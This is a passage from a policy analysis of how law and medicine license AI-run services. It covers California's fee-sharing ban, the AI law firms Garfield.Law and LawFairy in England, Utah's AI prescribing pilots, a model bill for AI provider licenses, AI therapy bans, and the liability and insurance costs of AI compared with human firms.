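In October 2025 California's governor signed Assembly Bill 931, which prohibits California lawyers from sharing fees with out-of-state ABS firms. It applies to contracts made from January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Elser, each violation carries a fine of $10,000 or three times the consumer's losses, whichever is greater, and the state bar may also discipline the lawyer. Opponents challenged the law on constitutional grounds, but the court refused to suspend it and the case was dismissed.

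To comply with the law, Eleos LLP, an Arizona firm affiliated with the California firm Wisner Baum, soon removed its owners who were not lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Crackdown on Fee Sharing Prompts Firm to Ditch Owners* (2026). Eleos evidently valued access to California more than keeping its outside owners. California could not change Arizona's ownership rule, but it could punish its own lawyers for working with the firms that the rule allowed.

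This is a rare example of a jurisdiction successfully defending its rule against a looser one elsewhere. It worked because the Arizona firms still needed lawyers licensed in California, much as Uber needed local drivers in Denmark. The same method would not work against a chatbot company, which can give advice in California without a partner there.

Other states have also resisted. Florida, Maryland and Texas have restricted lawyers from associating with ABS firms from elsewhere, and bills with the same aim were advancing in Colorado and Illinois in April 2026. Colorado's chamber of commerce and trial lawyers' association both supported that state's bill. The two groups are usually opponents, but businesses dislike investors who finance lawsuits against them, and trial lawyers don't want well-funded competitors. Washington State's bar association, however, has approved a pilot program for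 outside ownership.

California's law has gaps that an AI company could use. It allows flat fees that don't depend on how much a client recovers, which probably lets law firms keep buying billing and computing services from outside companies. Suppose a lawyer is the sole owner of a firm that earns $1 million a year in fees and pays an AI company a flat $700,000 a year for software that runs its cases. The lawyer shares no fees, but most of the revenue goes to the AI company and its software makes most of the decisions.

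The statute's definition of an ABS might still cover such a firm. It includes businesses that allow "ownership or decision making by nonlawyers," and Wilson Elser notes that the law does not define decision making. An AI system is not a lawyer, but the legislature was thinking of investors, and a court might well conclude that "nonlawyers" means people. If courts did extend the definition to software, it would come closer to protecting human-run firms than any other ownership rule in this section. California could then punish its lawyers for sharing fees with an out-of-state firm that let AI decide its cases. But the ban on fee-sharing lasts only until January 1, 2030, and does not apply to firms based in California.

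### England's AI law firms

England ended lawyer-only ownership of law firms with an act of Parliament in 2007. It also reserves less work for lawyers than American states do. Anyone may give general legal advice, but only authorized people may do certain tasks, such as conducting a lawsuit for someone else. An AI company that wants to take clients' cases to court therefore has a reason to become a regulated law firm.

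In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorized Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, founded it to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Young got the idea from his brother-in-law, a plumber who often wrote off unpaid bills because going to court took too much time and money.

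Garfield charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter threatening to sue, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Once a case reaches court, it takes the small fixed costs that the losing side must pay. The work is divided between the software and the client:

| Stage | What the software does | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the debt | Checks whether it is too late to sue and whether the debtor is solvent, then advises whether there is a claim | Uploads the invoice and any contract |
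| First letters | Drafts a reminder or a threat to sue | Reviews the facts and approves the letter |
| Debtor's reply | Reviews the reply and drafts a response | Supplies missing information and approves the response |
| Court claim | Prepares the claim and answers any defense | Approves each step |
| Trial | Assembles the documents and writes an outline of the argument | Attends, with or without a barrister |

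The SRA spent eight months examining Garfield before approving it. Garfield is not allowed to propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases. It must carry insurance, and named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong.

In June 2026 Garfield announced its first court victory, a £7,000 award at Wandsworth County Court. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026), a freelancer had used Garfield to pursue a hospitality business that hadn't paid her for human resources work. The software helped her write to the business, start the case and answer a counterclaim. Shortly before the trial, the firm hired a junior barrister, Dominic Li, who represented her at the three-hour hearing against the business's own barrister. The award shows that Garfield can prepare a case well enough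 for a human advocate to win it, but one case can't show how often that happens.

In February 2026, the SRA authorized a second AI firm, LawFairy, which analyzes whether people qualify for visas, sponsorship or citizenship (Thomas, 2026, *UK's SRA takes unprecedented approach in authorising AI-enabled law firms*). LawFairy applies fixed rules to cases that depend on objective criteria. If a case requires judgment, such as whether an applicant is believable, the system organizes the evidence and flags it for a person. Clients can ask for a regulated human adviser at any stage. An SRA spokesperson said LawFairy went through the same authorization as any other law firm.

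By April 2026 no other country had authorized AI firms in this way. Daniel Lundqvist, an officer of the International Bar Association's technology committee, stressed that the SRA permits them only in narrow, standardized areas of law. Small debts are a particularly easy place to start, because few lawyers would take a £500 claim and hardly any lose business to Garfield.

### Who makes the decisions at Garfield

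Whether a law firm is human-run depends on who inside the firm decides what to advise and what to write, and at Garfield this is mostly software. Young told Legal Futures that the client provides the facts and the system recommends what to do. The client's approval of every step does not make Garfield human-run, because clients of ordinary law firms also decide whether to sue or settle.

Garfield's human staff still decide which cases it accepts, what it charges and how the software works. The firm had about 15 people when it opened, including four solicitors and a barrister. Garfield combines a language model with an expert system, which follows rules that people wrote in advance, and Young says that the expert system has overall control. In a sense, its designers have already made many of the decisions in each case. LawFairy also relies on fixed rules, so the people who wrote them arguably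 decide its routine cases, even if no lawyer looks at the client's file.

At first, Young reviewed every document the system generated. In 2026, a lawyer still checked any document the language model had helped write before it was sent. But Young told Thomas that lawyers rarely need to change anything, and that human review may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit." He had planned from the beginning to move to checking only a sample.

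The firm's prices limit how much checking it can afford. Suppose a solicitor's time costs £1 a minute and a proper check takes five minutes. Before any other costs, a £7.50 letter would pay for seven and a half minutes and the £2 reminder for two. Checking every reminder would lose the firm at least £3 on each one, while checking one in ten would cost an average of 50p per reminder.

By this report's definition, Garfield's casework is already close to AI-run, and reviewing only a sample of it would remove most of the remaining doubt, though people still manage the company. The SRA's rules do not prevent this. They make named solicitors responsible for the results, which is a strong reason to supervise the system as long as supervision catches errors. If Young is right that human review could start to add more errors than it removes, the same responsibility would give the solicitors a reason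 to stop reviewing.

Human-run firms can also use Garfield. Young says law firms quickly saw that it would let them handle more small debt claims without hiring more staff, and that they could win clients who prefer human oversight. This would preserve those firms' market position, and perhaps their control, but they would hire fewer junior staff than they otherwise would have. Young expects clients with larger cases to keep wanting human lawyers. For now they have little choice, because neither AI firm the SRA has authorized offers to take such cases.

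## Medicine: AI prescribing in Utah and the campaign to license AI providers

England's regulator could fit Garfield into rules that already let companies own law firms. American medicine has no similar route for an AI company, because state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe drugs (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An AI company also needs permission more in medicine than in law, because ChatGPT can draft a motion for anyone, but a pharmacist won't fill a prescription without a licensed prescriber's authorization. Utah has responded by agreeing not to enforce some of its rules against particular companies, and a think tank wants other states to give AI companies their own medical licenses.

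### How Utah suspends a licensing rule

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. A company that thinks a state rule blocks its product can ask the office for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which sets the rule aside or changes how the company may satisfy it. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the state may extend it twice, by a year each time.

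A company that wants an agreement has to persuade two state offices. The legislature, whose members doctors can lobby, does not vote on individual agreements. This makes a licensing rule much easier to suspend than to repeal. Repeals are rare, whereas Utah agreed to relax health care rules for at least five companies in about a year. But the relief is temporary, and the state can end an agreement at any time for any reason.

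An agreement restrains only the state's own enforcement, so injured patients can still sue and federal law still applies. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said the pilots raise several questions under federal drug law, including whether the software is a medical device that needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission and whether only human doctors may prescribe. Utah's AI office says its pilots do not interfere with the agency's authority.

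### What Doctronic's software may do

Doctronic, a startup founded in 2023, runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with human doctors for $39. In October 2025, Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed the first agreement to let AI renew prescriptions, which is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The service opened to patients in January 2026 and charged $4 per renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Gizmodo reported that Doctronic planned to bill insurers or charge an annual fee later.

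A patient first proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the photograph against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. If the answers fit the software's guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. The software can't start a new drug or change a dose.

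The agreement covers about 190 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion is not strict, because the memorandum proposes blood tests for patients who renew chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that stayed on the list.

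Doctors check less of the work as the pilot advances. Under the signed agreement, a Utah-licensed doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly and doctors review every decision afterward. In the third phase, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement requires the second phase, but some accounts, including Dinsmore's, leave it out and say the 10% sample starts right after the first.

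Even in the third phase, every prescription carries the name and license of a human doctor. In the agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing also promises not to discipline that doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, provided that the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The AI office's FAQ describes the standards for licensed professionals as "untouched", but this clause suspends part of their enforcement. A doctor elsewhere who signed thousands of prescriptions without looking at them would risk losing their license, but Utah has removed much of that risk for one company's doctors.

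Some places that renew prescriptions already gave them little human review. In its memorandum, the AI office describes clinics where a covering doctor works through refill requests while paying little attention to each patient's recent tests. It also notes that Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval. Licensing law had therefore reserved the signing of prescriptions for doctors without ensuring that they spent much time on the decision. The office acknowledges, however, that a pharmacist may know the patient and that missing records matter most in long-term illness.

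### What the first five months showed

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot, when doctors still checked every renewal. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor, for reasons such as needing new laboratory tests, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

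Reports give two different figures for how often doctors agreed with a recommended renewal, 91% and 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference. The first doctor agreed 91% of the time and asked for more information in the other cases, which a second doctor then reviewed. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate.

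Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but the second approved | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor approved | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this was right | 193 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought it overcautious | 87 |

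The 91% figure is the better measure of agreement. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had rechecked the 655 approvals, they would probably have questioned some of them.

The doctors worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about. The state has started an independent review. In a letter about the pilot, the American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, argued that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe to use independently. It added that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

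The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives a more favorable comparison, in which doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, the software may be about as good at this task as a typical reviewer. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs in a second pilot, to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fail that test. A human doctor might fail it too if doctors reading the same file disagree about one case in eleven, although they may disagree less about Legion's narrower list of drugs.

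About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that there had been no serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

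The first two phases are too small to rule out rare harms. If no serious harm occurs in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is 0.24% for the 1,250 patients in the original plan. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of Utahns might use the system in its first year. At a rate of 0.24%, 48 of every 20,000 patients would be seriously injured. The true rate could be lower, and delays in getting medicine also injure people.

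### Why a company would want fewer referrals

The results also help estimate how much human time the service needs. If a doctor spends five minutes on each case and costs $2 a minute, the rate in the earlier invented example, every request in the first phase would cost $10 in doctors' time. Doctronic charges $4 per request, so it would lose at least $6 on each one.

In the third phase, 100 requests at the pilot's rates would lead to 28 referrals, which would take doctors 140 minutes. Checking a tenth of the other 72 requests would take another 36 minutes. The average would be 1.76 minutes per request, or $3.52, with referrals accounting for nearly four fifths of it. A doctor who works 100,000 minutes a year could handle 20,000 requests in the first phase and almost 57,000 in the third.

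If Doctronic eliminated the referrals that doctors called overcautious, its cost per request would fall to $2.74. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Patients might benefit too, since an unnecessary referral delays their medicine. But the AI office claims in its FAQ that companies gain nothing under its agreements by referring fewer patients, while in this example Doctronic would save 78 cents a request. The state's auditors should therefore examine the referral rate as closely as the sample of renewals.

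### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. Its members wrote that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgment, because a patient's dose may need to change or a new drug may interact with an old one. They also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect patients.

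The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that doctors were still approving every renewal. It added that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, that they should have discussed it in a public meeting, and that the board is only advisory.

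Licensing can protect incumbents well when their profession controls the agency that grants permission. In Utah, the Division of Professional Licensing holds that power, and the board lost because it could embarrass the division but not overrule it.

Public criticism still had some effect. In May, after members of the medical and pharmacy boards had criticized the drug list, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. It also proposed screening patients on blood thinners for signs of bleeding before each refill and requiring them to see a doctor after about 90 days. Doctronic's terms of service had denied any liability for malpractice and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice waiver deleted and the cap lifted for the pilot's renewals. According to the FAQ, flecainide has since been removed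 from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

The state also now requires the software to complete 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, instead of 250 overall, before it may send renewals by itself. The original list sorts drugs into at least nine classes. If the groups follow these classes, doctors will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance, which makes the period of full human review much longer.

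The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals. The office has asked for help evaluating about 40 of them. Doctors have gained a say in how the pilots work but still cannot veto them.

### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's software decides on the first prescription, whereas a renewal relies on an earlier decision by a human. An adult with mild or moderate acne scans their face with the company's app and answers questions about their health. The AI scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

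Press coverage conflicts on whether a doctor reviews each case. *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reported that Utah had let AI prescribe without a doctor, while other outlets described doctors approving every prescription. Under the state's published terms, both descriptions apply, at different stages. At first, two independent Utah doctors must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. If they agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, and it never misses a case it should have refused, the company can apply to have doctors review its prescriptions weekly, after patients have received them. In the long run, doctors must check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

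The patient numbers are less certain. ASCO AI in Oncology and TechSpot both give 100 patients for the first stage. For the second stage, ASCO AI in Oncology gives 500 patients with daily reviews, while TechSpot gives 400 with weekly reviews. The state's terms support the weekly schedule.

Acne is an easy place to begin because the creams rarely do worse than irritate the skin, and the app must turn away minors, pregnant women and anyone with severe acne. Nolla's software can choose only from treatment plans that people approved in advance, so its designers have arguably made many of the decisions already, as with LawFairy's fixed rules. But the pilot moves AI from continuing a doctor's plan to making a diagnosis. Two more pilots, one for refills and one for pelvic floor exercises, had won approval by October but had not yet started.

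Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warns that designs like these make human review intermittent instead of continuous. TechTarget reports a related worry from Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, that once a health system has accepted a tool, its maker may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny the first version received. Utah can cancel an agreement if this happens, but cancelling will be harder once many patients rely on the service, as New York's politicians found with Uber.

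### The Cicero Institute's license for AI companies

Utah's agreements expire and cover one company at a time. The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, wants states to create a permanent license instead. Its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would establish a new kind of health care provider called an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider".

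Cicero's license would belong to a company, unlike a doctor's license. The bill distinguishes among AI that only informs or advises, AI that acts under a clinician's supervision, and AI that acts alone. A company with permission for the last kind could let its software diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human looking at each case. The company would have a medical director, a licensed doctor who oversees its safety rules and the range of conditions it treats, but the law would not require any human time per patient (m = 0 in the earlier notation).

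Several provisions would make it hard for doctors to obstruct these companies:

| Provision | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The state must decide within 90 days of a complete application | Officials can't stall a newcomer for years, as certificate-of-need appeals do |
| Rules must protect health, not established professions' income | Companies gain an argument for challenging restrictive rules |
| The governing board needs a two-thirds vote to restrict AI | A minority of members can block a restriction |
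| Insurers may not refuse a necessary service solely because AI delivers it | Companies get access to patients who don't pay for themselves |
| New entrants get a cap on damages for pain and suffering | Errors cost them less than they might cost a doctor |

The two-thirds rule appears in the bill's summary, but the bill's text describes a weaker board. Nine members, four of them clinicians, would advise a state official who makes the rules and has final authority, so the board's votes would not be binding. Cicero offers different versions of the bill, which may explain the mismatch. If a state gave such a board binding power under the two-thirds rule, a restriction would need six votes. Even if all four clinicians and the public's representative wanted one, they would need a vote from one of the other four members, whom the governor would choose for expertise in fields such as technology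 and health administration.

Cicero argues mainly that patients will use AI regardless of the law, so states should supervise it. A licensed company would have to carry malpractice insurance and report injuries, while a consumer app that only offers information does neither. This is a reasonable argument for some form of licensing, which Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also called for. The argument is weaker for the damages cap and the two-thirds rule, since neither makes patients safer.

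In its pitch to legislators, the Cicero Institute also openly appeals to competition between states. *The AI Clinical Services Act*, its summary of the bill for states, calls the bill's economic development plan an "Anti-California" strategy. The institute argues that because states such as California, Colorado and Illinois restrict AI, companies will bring their jobs and capital to a state with clear and welcoming rules. A state could attract a company's offices this way, but a license from Utah or Texas would not by itself let the company treat patients in California, just as Arizona's law firms need California lawyers to work in California. The bill provides for recognizing other states with similar sandboxes, so a group of welcoming states could form a larger market.

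Such bills have not yet succeeded. Versions in Idaho and Iowa both failed. Cicero has since published a revised version, dated August 2026, and the bill has spread to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose *Clinical AI Services Act* has the same wording in its definitions. ALEC brings together conservative state legislators and businesses and circulates model bills, so legislators in more states may soon see this one.

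If a state did pass it, human-run practices would lose the advantage that only their owners and employees can hold a license. Established AI companies might then gain an advantage over newcomers, who would have to match their insurance, performance data and experience with the regulator. Cicero's finding against protectionism is directed at traditional health professions, but an AI company could also lobby for rules that only large AI companies can afford.

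### Doctors, nurses and the AI therapy bans

Doctors have resisted these plans, as Thornton and Timmons's account would predict. The American College of Physicians objects to any renewal that a doctor doesn't review at the time. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organization, published its own framework in October 2026. For years it has preferred the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", to stress that the technology should assist doctors.

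National Nurses United, the country's largest union of registered nurses, has raised similar objections, arguing that employers use AI to override nurses' judgment and to justify hiring fewer of them. In 2025 Oregon passed a law that bars anything nonhuman from using the title "nurse". California's *Business and Professions Code section 4999.9* is broader and lets the state act against a developer whose AI uses words that falsely imply a health care license.

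These laws restrict the use of a title but not the work itself, so a chatbot in California may still discuss a patient's symptoms as long as it doesn't call itself a doctor. But they could be a first step toward licensing, as milder policies often were in the history Carollo and colleagues traced.

Illinois has gone much further for psychotherapy. A law it passed in August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and forbids them to let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may handle scheduling and notes, and may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada's law, from June 2025, prohibits companies from offering AI programmed to do what a licensed mental health professional does, or claiming that their AI can do it. The maximum penalty is $15,000.

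The Illinois law comes closer to protecting human-run organizations than anything in Utah's agreements. It requires a person to conduct the therapy conversation, which takes most of an hour, so a therapist could not comply by spending half a minute signing off on the software's work. A therapy practice could automate its office work without losing clients to a competitor that needed no therapists. The provision on treatment plans is weaker because the therapist could approve whatever the software drafted.

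Both laws are easier to enforce against a company that sells therapy than against a general chatbot. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce may get much of what they would want from a therapist, though OpenAI has not advertised therapy. Illinois also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so a company could call its product a wellness coach. Prescribing laws are harder to avoid because the patient wants a drug, and a company like Doctronic needs a pharmacist to dispense it.

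Utah again took a different approach, with a 2025 law that lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that the user is talking to AI and limit what they do with personal information. The motives for the bans are probably as mixed as those for older licensing laws. Reports of chatbots harming vulnerable people gave legislators a good reason to act, and therapists had a good reason of their own to support the bans.

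### Proposals for a single federal license

Advocates of clinical AI are also lobbying for a single federal license, which would spare companies from applying state by state. This would be an abrupt change, because the federal government has so far overridden state licensing rules only in narrower ways. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, lets its doctors treat veterans in any state if they are licensed in one.

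The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would remove only one federal obstacle to AI prescribing. It would let AI count as a prescriber under federal drug law if the Food and Drug Administration had authorized the system and the state had agreed. Every state would therefore keep a veto. A full federal license would remove that veto and much of the value of bans such as Illinois's.

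Campaigners for AI medicine differ over whether states or the federal government should regulate it. Cicero's bill asserts each state's authority over medical practice and describes clinical AI as a professional service, to try to keep it from being federally regulated as a device. That approach suits a company that expects the Food and Drug Administration to be slow, while a federal license suits one that wants a national market at once and has the money to satisfy a demanding regulator. Doctors may find it easier to defeat one bill in Congress than repeated bills in fifty state legislatures, but if they lose in Congress, no state will be able to protect them.

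### The ban on corporate medicine and the way around it

Most states also restrict who may own a medical practice. Under the corporate practice of medicine doctrine, a company owned by laypeople may not practice medicine or, in many states, employ doctors to do so. The reasoning is similar to that for requiring lawyers to own law firms, but the exceptions are broad. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 1997 that licensed hospitals could employ doctors, and many other states also allow this.

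Investors have long worked around the doctrine with two linked companies. A doctor owns the medical practice, which employs the clinicians and treats the patients. Investors own a management company, which supplies the practice with offices, staff, software, marketing and billing. The practice pays the management company a fee that can absorb most of the profit. A further contract often restricts the doctor's right to sell the practice, so the management company can replace a doctor who stops cooperating. On paper, the investors control only the business and leave all medical decisions to the doctor. Much of the telehealth industry uses this structure.

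An AI-run firm could easily copy the ownership structure. One doctor could own the practice in each state, and the AI company could supply the software as a management service. The contracts would look much like those of an ordinary telehealth company.

Medical decisions raise a harder problem. In an ordinary practice, the management company can pressure clinicians, but the clinicians still see the patients and decide on their treatment. If the management company's software makes the diagnosis and chooses the drug, the company is arguably practicing medicine itself, because it controls each decision more directly than a manager who sets a quota. A doctor who allowed this could also face discipline for helping an unlicensed business practice medicine. Cicero's bill includes a limited waiver of the corporate practice rules for licensed AI companies, apparently to address this problem.

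Without a waiver, an AI-run firm would probably have a doctor approve the software's treatment rules in advance and then sign each prescription. Utah's FAQ describes a similar arrangement, in which a doctor approves each refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set". It is unclear whether a court elsewhere would accept a protocol approved months earlier as a doctor's decision. If the court required doctors to give each patient real attention, the firm would have to employ many more of them, though they could still rely heavily on the software's recommendations.

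Some states are now trying to enforce the separation between doctors and managers. California passed a law in 2025 that bars private equity groups and hedge funds from interfering with doctors' clinical judgment, including by dictating how many patients they see. Because the law targets those investors, it might not cover an AI company with other kinds of owners. Oregon's stricter law, from the same year, limits the contracts that let a management company choose a practice's owner, and it stops most people from running a practice and its management company at the same time. But it exempts practices that treat Oregonians only by telemedicine and have no physical location in the state, which is how an AI-run practice would most likely operate.

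## Malpractice, product liability and fiduciary duty

Patients can still sue an AI-run practice that gets around the licensing and ownership rules. The threat of a lawsuit could help human professionals compete, but it can also help an AI-run firm that makes fewer mistakes, as the earlier cost example showed.

### Careless professionals and defective products

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and injured her as a result. A doctor is not liable for a mistake that competent colleagues could also have made. The doctor's employer usually has to pay for the doctor's negligence. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by buying a diagnostic tool without checking that it works on the hospital's own patients.

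Strict product liability applies to companies that make or sell products. A patient injured by a defective scanner does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But if she blames the scanner's design, most American courts expect her to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Missing one patient's tumor does not by itself make software defective. If the software misses one tumor in a hundred and no other design would have caught more, the developer has a good defense.

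American courts have often treated software as a service or as information, which would put it outside product liability, but this is changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character.AI, the companion chatbot company. In Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*, Kahana points to two verdicts from March 2026. New Mexico won $375 million in penalties from Meta for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, and a California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube for negligent design. Kahana expects plaintiffs to use the same approach against AI that does the work of licensed professions. Both verdicts concerned social media, though, and the larger penalty rested on a consumer protection law, so they don't settle how courts will treat an AI doctor.

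### Whom a patient can sue

When AI contributes to an injury, there are usually three possible defendants:

| Defendant | Usual claim | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising professional | Carelessly followed or ignored the software | Competent colleagues would have done the same |
| Firm that deployed the AI | Answers for its staff, or chose and monitored the AI carelessly | Its staff were careful and it tested the AI properly |
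| Developer | Defective design or inadequate warnings | A professional made the final decision |

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful death case over software that screened patients for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A doctor's sign-off can therefore be valuable to an AI company even if the doctor adds nothing to the decision, because it gives the patient someone else to sue.

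An AI-run practice that removes the doctor gives up this defense, but federal approval might give it another. The US Supreme Court held in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) that approval through the most demanding federal review of medical devices blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. Few AI products go through that review, but those that do could gain a defense that doctors don't have.

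For now, human-run hospitals carry much of the risk of using AI. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that health care providers remain liable in most states and describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents. Some contracts also contain indemnification clauses, in which one side promises to cover the other's legal losses. A hospital that signs one in a developer's favor could end up paying for the developer's mistakes as well as its own. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants to tackle these clauses.

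### What a lower error rate is worth

An invented example shows how liability affects competition. The figures are illustrative. Suppose a serious error causes H = $10,000 of harm, a human-run firm makes one in 2% of cases and an AI-run firm makes one in 1%. If each firm pays for all of its errors, the expected cost per case is

human-run: 0.02 × $10,000 = $200

AI-run: 0.01 × $10,000 = $100.

Equal rules therefore give the AI-run firm a $100 advantage. To remove it, insurers would have to charge the AI-run firm twice its expected loss. Even this would not make the two firms' total costs equal. The table adds the $120 and $5 that they spent on each case in the earlier example, with no human time required by law:

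| Firm | Cost of the work | Insurance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run | $120 | $200 | $320 |
| AI-run, charged its expected loss | $5 | $100 | $105 |
| AI-run, charged double | $5 | $200 | $205 |
| AI-run, charged 3.15 times its expected loss | $5 | $315 | $320 |

If the AI's error rate were above 3.15%, liability would make the AI-run firm the more expensive of the two, but patients would have good reason to avoid it anyway.

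The law could hold AI-run firms to a stricter rule than human-run firms. Suppose an AI-run firm must pay for every error, while a human-run firm pays only for errors that fall below the standard of care. If only half of the human errors do, the human-run firm pays in 1% of cases, and each firm has an expected liability cost of $100. The stricter rule would remove the AI-run firm's advantage in liability, though that firm would still do the work for $115 less. A cap on damages for AI companies, like the one in Cicero's bill, would increase their advantage.

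Most injured patients never make a claim. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined records of 1984 New York hospital patients, estimated that fewer than 2% of those injured by negligence filed one. If only one in ten of the injured patients in the example claimed, liability would cost the human-run firm $20 a case and the AI-run firm $10. The $10 difference is too small to decide which firm survives. AI-run firms might face more claims than doctors do, because software can keep a full record of its questions and recommendations, and a large AI company is an attractive defendant.

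### Insurers and repeated mistakes

Insurers have a reason to charge more for covering AI than its average error rate alone would justify. Doctors mostly make mistakes independently, but a flaw in one model can injure patients in every clinic that uses it.

Suppose each firm in the example handles 100,000 cases a year. The human-run firm's errors cost about $20 million, and chance would rarely move the total by more than $1 million. The AI errs in 0.9% of cases in a normal year, but each year there is a 1% chance of a flawed update that injures another 10% of patients. Its average error rate is still

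0.9% + (1% × 10%) = 1%,

so its expected loss is $10 million. In the bad year, however, the loss is $109 million. An insurer that wanted to be able to pay for that year would need another $99 million in reserve. If holding this money costs 10% a year, it adds $9.9 million to the premiums, or $99 a case. The AI-run firm would pay $199 a case for insurance, almost exactly what the human-run firm pays, without any law that favors people.

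The extra charge could be much smaller, because insurers can spread the risk across unrelated kinds of business and a developer can release updates gradually, so that a flaw reaches few patients before someone notices it. Insurability also depends on what the law counts as the mistake. Kahana argued in his earlier Stanford Law School article that liability for each individual answer would be practically uninsurable, because every conversation could produce a lawsuit. He thinks liability for failing to build proper safeguards is more manageable.

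Some insurers have excluded AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to offer policies that excluded AI. Berkley's exclusion would apply to almost any use of AI by the policyholder. An exclusion like this would also affect a human-run law firm whose partners used a chatbot to draft a contract, so it protects firms that avoid AI altogether, which few human-run firms are likely to do.

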